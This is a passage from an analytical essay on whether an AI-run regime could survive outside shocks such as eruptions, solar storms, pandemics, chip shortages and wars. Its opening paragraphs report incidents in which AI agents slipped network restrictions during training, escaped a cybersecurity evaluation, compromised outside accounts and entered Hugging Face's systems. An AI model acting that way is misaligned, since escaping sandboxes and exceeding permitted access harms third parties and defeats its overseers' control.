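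Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. A regime would face the same difficulty with its AI officials, since it would want them to persist without ever exceeding their orders.

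Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a separate incident on 20 September. An OpenAI agent that was supposed to train without internet access found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly two and a half hours. An AI system in charge of weapons could do a great deal of damage in that time.

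According to Digital Trends, OpenAI has also spent months examining a much larger incident. Some of its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment, compromised outside accounts, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because more than one agent was involved, a regime could not simply assume that its voters and testers would go wrong independently.

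These incidents are strong evidence that nobody could safely hand a government to AI systems in 2026, but weaker evidence about what is feasible in the long run. OpenAI was developing commercial products in competition with other companies, whereas *AGI and Lock-in* describes a hypothetical regime that could spend decades testing a system before relying on it. The agents in these incidents also exceeded their instructions within hours or days, so the incidents do not show whether a system that starts out loyal would stay loyal for a century. No modern AI system has been in use long enough to test that.

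## Which outside shocks an AI-run regime would still face

An AI-run regime that never changed its goals or turned on itself could still lose its computers, its electricity or a war. Some shocks that ruined farming empires would matter much less to it, but others would matter more because it would depend on power grids and computer chips.

### Epidemics, eruptions and asteroids

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that natural disasters would pose little danger to the regime. It could keep copies of its software, and the equipment it needed to rebuild, at so many sites around the world that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

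On this argument, epidemics are no threat, because germs do not infect computers and the regime does not need people. This assumes that machines do all the physical work, such as mining ore and repairing power lines, as well as the administration.

Eruptions and asteroid impacts become global disasters mainly by filling the upper atmosphere with dust and sulfate. The sky darkens for years and plants die, followed by the animals and people who eat them. Machines don't need food, and the paper suggests that they could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sunlight returned. The regime would have to build up this supply beforehand, for a disaster that might not come for thousands of years. Supplying one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, for three years takes about 26 terawatt-hours, which a regime could store as nuclear fuel but hardly in batteries.

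The largest eruptions happen more often than earlier estimates suggested. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (2018) estimates that super-eruptions, which throw out at least 1,000 billion tonnes of material, occur about once every 17,000 years, with a 95 per cent range of 5,200 to 48,000 years. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) lists four from the past 100,000 years. All four came long before the first cities, so no state has experienced one.

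Smaller eruptions are much more common. Lin, in a dissertation on volcanic sulfate in ice cores, estimates that eruptions larger than Tambora's in 1815 happen once every 434 years on average, with around a 19 per cent chance of one in the next century. In SciTechDaily, Lara Mani, a researcher at CSER, gives a similar figure of one in six for a magnitude 7 eruption, which is about the size of Tambora's. Tambora did not bring down any Chinese dynasty, and a regime that did not depend on harvests would probably survive such an eruption more easily.

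*AGI and Lock-in* also relies on future technology to detect and deflect asteroids. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, learned that none of the existing proposals would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction. He explains in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* that an asteroid 10 km across has a thousand times the mass of one 1 km across, so it is about a thousand times harder to push off course. The danger is still small. Baum reports that astronomers have already found more than 90 per cent of the large objects that pass near the Earth, and none is heading for it. An impact big enough to melt the Earth's surface would destroy any regime confined to this planet, but nothing close to that size has struck in the past 100 million years.

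### If the regime still needs people

An AI-run regime would probably depend on human workers at first, perhaps for decades. During that time, an epidemic could stop it from making chips or repairing its power stations. Baum cites an estimate that a pandemic killing at least 0.1 per cent of humanity has a 1.6 per cent chance of starting in any given year. COVID-19 probably passed that threshold without ending any major state, so most pandemics of this size would be survivable. A deadlier one could do serious damage if it killed the few specialists who knew how to maintain an essential machine.

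A regime that needs workers also has to feed them. According to *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, the world has only about six months of food reserves, and a super-eruption could starve billions of people. Nuclear power would keep the computers running through years of dim sunlight, but the regime would need several years of food or a way to produce it without sunlight. Agrarian governments faced the same problem when several harvests failed in a row and their granaries held only enough for one bad year.

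A regime that doesn't need human labour might still need human consent, for example because its rules let voters replace the government. A disaster could then remove the government by making it unpopular. This need not count as a collapse, since *AGI and Lock-in* allows for institutions that resist every change except those made through an approved procedure.

If an AI-run regime's purpose was to look after people, an epidemic that killed most of them would defeat that purpose, even if the computers kept running and the regime survived.

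### Solar storms and power failures

The Sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of charged gas. If the cloud reaches Earth, it disturbs the magnetic field and drives electric currents through long power lines, which can shut down a grid or damage its transformers. Such a storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours in March 1989.

Agrarian empires had nothing that a solar storm could harm. The storm of 1859, known as the Carrington event, disrupted telegraphs, the only large electrical network of its day. Estimates of how often storms of this size occur range from once in 100 years to once in 500. Baum reports that in some studies a modern repeat would cause trillions of dollars in damage and take several years to recover from, though estimates vary widely. None of the studies suggests that civilisation would collapse, but he notes that nobody has examined that possibility directly.

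*Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century* (2024) counts five confirmed and three possible extreme bursts of solar particles in the past 10,000 years, or about one every thousand years. Two of them probably caused the radiocarbon jumps of 774 and 993 that researchers use to check tree-ring dates. No comparable burst has occurred since people built power grids, so the effect on a grid is largely guesswork.

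Estimates of how often even larger flares occur differ sixtyfold. The same study found that stars similar to the Sun produce flares of more than 10³⁴ ergs about once a century. *Stellar flares, superflares and coronal mass ejections* (2024) reports a rate for the Sun of about once every 6,000 years at that energy. The difference probably comes partly from how researchers decide which stars are similar enough to the Sun.

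Spreading computers across the world protects less against a solar storm than against an earthquake, because a storm can disturb the whole planet's magnetic field. Separate power supplies and spare transformers would help more. The cloud of solar gas that causes the storm usually takes at least half a day to arrive, which leaves time to disconnect vulnerable equipment. A regime that had made these preparations would probably survive a storm like that of 1859, but one that had put off the expense could lose power in many regions at once and have too few spare transformers to replace the damaged ones.

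### Computer viruses and deliberate attacks

*AGI and Lock-in* treats computer viruses as the machine equivalent of disease. Germs evolve because cells and viruses occasionally make mistakes when copying their genes. Error correction could make these mistakes extremely rare in software, so a harmful program would be unlikely to evolve by accident. Frequent resets and supervision would catch most of those that did.

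Error correction works well against accidental viruses but does not help much against designed ones. It preserves a security flaw as faithfully as everything else, so every copy would share the flaw. The paper's answer is to stop anyone from building a designed virus. That would require close surveillance of everyone with a computer and the necessary skill, including any AI systems that were not loyal to the regime. This surveillance would not reach a foreign government.

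A cyberattack also differs from a natural shock in that the attacker chooses when and where it happens. An eruption is no more likely during a blackout than at any other time, but an attacker could wait for a blackout before striking. An attacker could also disable several sites at once, even if they would almost never fail together by chance.

### A few chip plants and data centres

Software can be copied at very little cost, but the industry that makes and powers computers is far harder to copy, and in 2026 it was highly concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other companies, had 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of that year, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), citing the research firm TrendForce. Chang and Huang (2026), in *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry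 market in 2025*, give its share as 64.4 per cent for 2024 and 69.9 per cent for 2025. Samsung, the second-largest producer, had only 5.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover sales of all kinds of chips, so they do not show exactly how concentrated AI chip production is.

Baum cites research that names Taiwan as one of seven places where an eruption could do outsized damage to the world economy. A modest eruption there might therefore matter more to an AI-run regime than a much larger one elsewhere. The regime's existing chips would go on working, so it would not fail at once. Suppose that a tenth of the chips still working wear out each year. About 59 per cent would be left after five years and 35 per cent after ten. A regime that needed half its chips could therefore survive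 if new plants took five years to build, but not if they took ten.

Ownership of computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though its data do not cover every owner. Each company has data centres in many places, so a fire or flood at one site would destroy only a small part of the total. A flaw in the software that one company uses to manage all its sites could do much more damage.

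An AI-run regime would also have some slack in its supply of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading AI developers combined probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A regime that controlled all of it could lose half and still have more than those developers use today. But it would need more than they do, since it would have to run an army and an economy.

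### Rival powers and world government

An AI army can lose to a better AI army. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids this problem by assuming that the regime already has uncontested military and economic dominance. The argument needs this assumption because it relies on the regime being able to build far more loyal AI systems than there are people or disloyal AI systems, and to use them to watch anyone who might become dangerous. A rival with similar resources could build its own loyal systems and keep copies of them in many places, so neither side could supervise the other.

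A rival would also make it riskier for the regime to keep its goals stable by halting research, because the regime could fall behind in weapons. The paper mentions a similar case in Japan, which had almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its long isolation. The government started to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Even rare wars would greatly shorten the regime's expected life. If it fought one major war a century and had a 10 per cent chance of losing each, its risk of ending would be about 0.1 per cent a year and its median life about 690 years. Even perfect protection against volcanoes would make little difference.

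Rivalry can make harmless natural events dangerous too. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American early-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Baum also cites seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space hit the Earth and prompted a military reaction.

The threat of invasion would end only if no rival remained, which in practice means a world government or something close to it. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that such a government would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted one. They point out that China already governs close to a fifth of humanity, and that a world government has not been technologically possible for long, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence that it isn't feasible. Those are reasonable points about feasibility, but the regime would still have to establish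 such a government, by agreement or by force.

No country was near uncontested dominance in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, far less than American companies did. But China has nuclear weapons, so a large lead in chips does not give the United States that dominance.

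A world government would turn foreign enemies into possible rebels. They would live on the same land, perhaps with the same grievances, but an attack by them would now be an internal revolt instead of an outside shock. In James Bennett's simulation of competing states, the largest empires all collapsed from within. An AI-run regime would have an advantage over those empires if its soldiers and officials were loyal machines. But it would still have to take weapons and computing power from its former rivals, who might fight to keep them. A world government could therefore face some of its greatest dangers while it was forming.

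*AGI and Lock-in* adds that the regime might have to stop people from leaving to settle space independently, because their civilisation could later return as a rival. Alien civilisations are the one exception to the paper's claim that a dominant regime could hold off its opponents. The regime could not prevent their rise, and they might already be stronger when it first met them. According to models the paper cites, such a meeting is probably billions of years away. Aliens are therefore a serious reason to doubt that a regime could last trillions of years, but not that it could last a few million.

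### What Ord's estimate counts

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that nature would not end an AI-run regime for at least millions of years. It starts from an estimate in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have an even chance of surviving it for about 690,000 years. The paper predicts that an AI civilisation would survive longer, since it would not depend on plants or be vulnerable to disease.

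The estimate rests largely on humanity's record of survival. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and if the risk of extinction had been 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 500 million. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record to show that the yearly risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago, they found that it is probably below 1 in 870,000, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century.

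This is good evidence about extinction, but an AI-run regime could end much more easily than the human species. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live. The Ming dynasty fell during a drought that most of China's people survived. Ord's measure would count humanity as surviving any disaster that left a few million people alive and able to rebuild, even if every government in the world had disappeared.

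Baum also objects that the record applies to the future only if the danger has stayed about the same, and most of those 2,000 centuries passed before there were any cities, let alone power grids. Hunter-gatherers could live through a severe solar storm and notice only strange lights in the sky, so their survival is almost no evidence about whether a data centre would survive one.

The estimate also leaves out dangers that people create, which Ord considers far greater. He told 80,000 Hours that he puts total existential risk this century at about one in six. A dominant regime might prevent nuclear war and the design of new diseases, but this would depend on its control over people, and the natural record provides no evidence about that control.

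Ord's figure could be too high for some hazards. A disease that killed every human would be an existential catastrophe, but a regime that needed no people might survive it. His estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk to an AI-run regime.

### How much risk would remain

In the invented example of lifespans, ending decay only doubled a state's median life, from about 137 to 277 years. A median life of a million years would require a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.00007 per cent, some 3,600 times lower than the 0.25 per cent faced by the state that never decayed.

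That example had a dangerous shock every 20 years, and one shock in 20 was fatal. At the same rate, a regime would face about 50,000 dangerous shocks over a million years. To have an even chance of surviving them all, no more than about one in 72,000 could be fatal.

Redundancy could achieve this in theory. Suppose each shock has a 5 per cent chance of destroying any particular site, the sites fail independently, and the regime can rebuild from a single survivor. With three sites, one shock in 8,000 would destroy them all. A fourth site would reduce that to one in 160,000, which is more than enough protection.

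The regime would still be vulnerable to shocks that hit all its sites at once, such as a cyberattack on shared software. If just one shock in 1,000 did this, the regime's median lifespan would be less than 14,000 years, however many sites it built. Settlements on other planets would help against eruptions and most asteroids, but not against a flaw in software they all used.

Nobody has measured the risk that outside shocks pose to an AI-run regime. The closest historical figure comes from Ciliberti's 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average. That implies a risk of about 0.34 per cent a year from all causes, which is about 4,800 times the rate that would give a regime a median life of a million years. Even if outside shocks caused only a tenth of those endings, the risk from them would be about 480 times that rate.

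Researchers have estimated how often some natural hazards occur. The last column below uses those estimates to give the largest share of events that could end the regime while still allowing it a median life of a million years, if that hazard were the only danger.

| Hazard | Estimated frequency | Expected number in a million years | Largest share that could be fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic killing at least 0.1% of humanity | 1.6% chance a year | 16,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
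| Solar storm like that of 1859 | Every 100 to 500 years | 2,000 to 10,000 | Between 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 2,900 |
| Eruption larger than Tambora's | Every 434 years | 2,300 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Extreme burst of solar particles | About every 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Super-eruption | Every 17,000 years | 59 | 1 in 85 |

The figure for super-eruptions looks achievable for a regime that did not need sunlight. The figure for pandemics would be easy to meet unless the regime needed people, in which case it would be very hard. The regime would also have to survive thousands of solar storms and maintain its protective equipment during the centuries between them. Because all these hazards would threaten the same regime, each would have to be fatal even less often than the table allows. Cyberattacks and wars would add to the total risk, and nobody has a reliable long-run frequency for either.

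A new regime could not show from its own record that its risk of failure was very low. Baum's rule of thumb for events that have never happened puts the yearly risk at about 1/(3*n*) after *n* years without a failure. A regime that had lasted a century could claim a risk of about 1 in 300 a year. It would have to last about 480,000 years before its survival alone supported a figure of 1 in 1.4 million.
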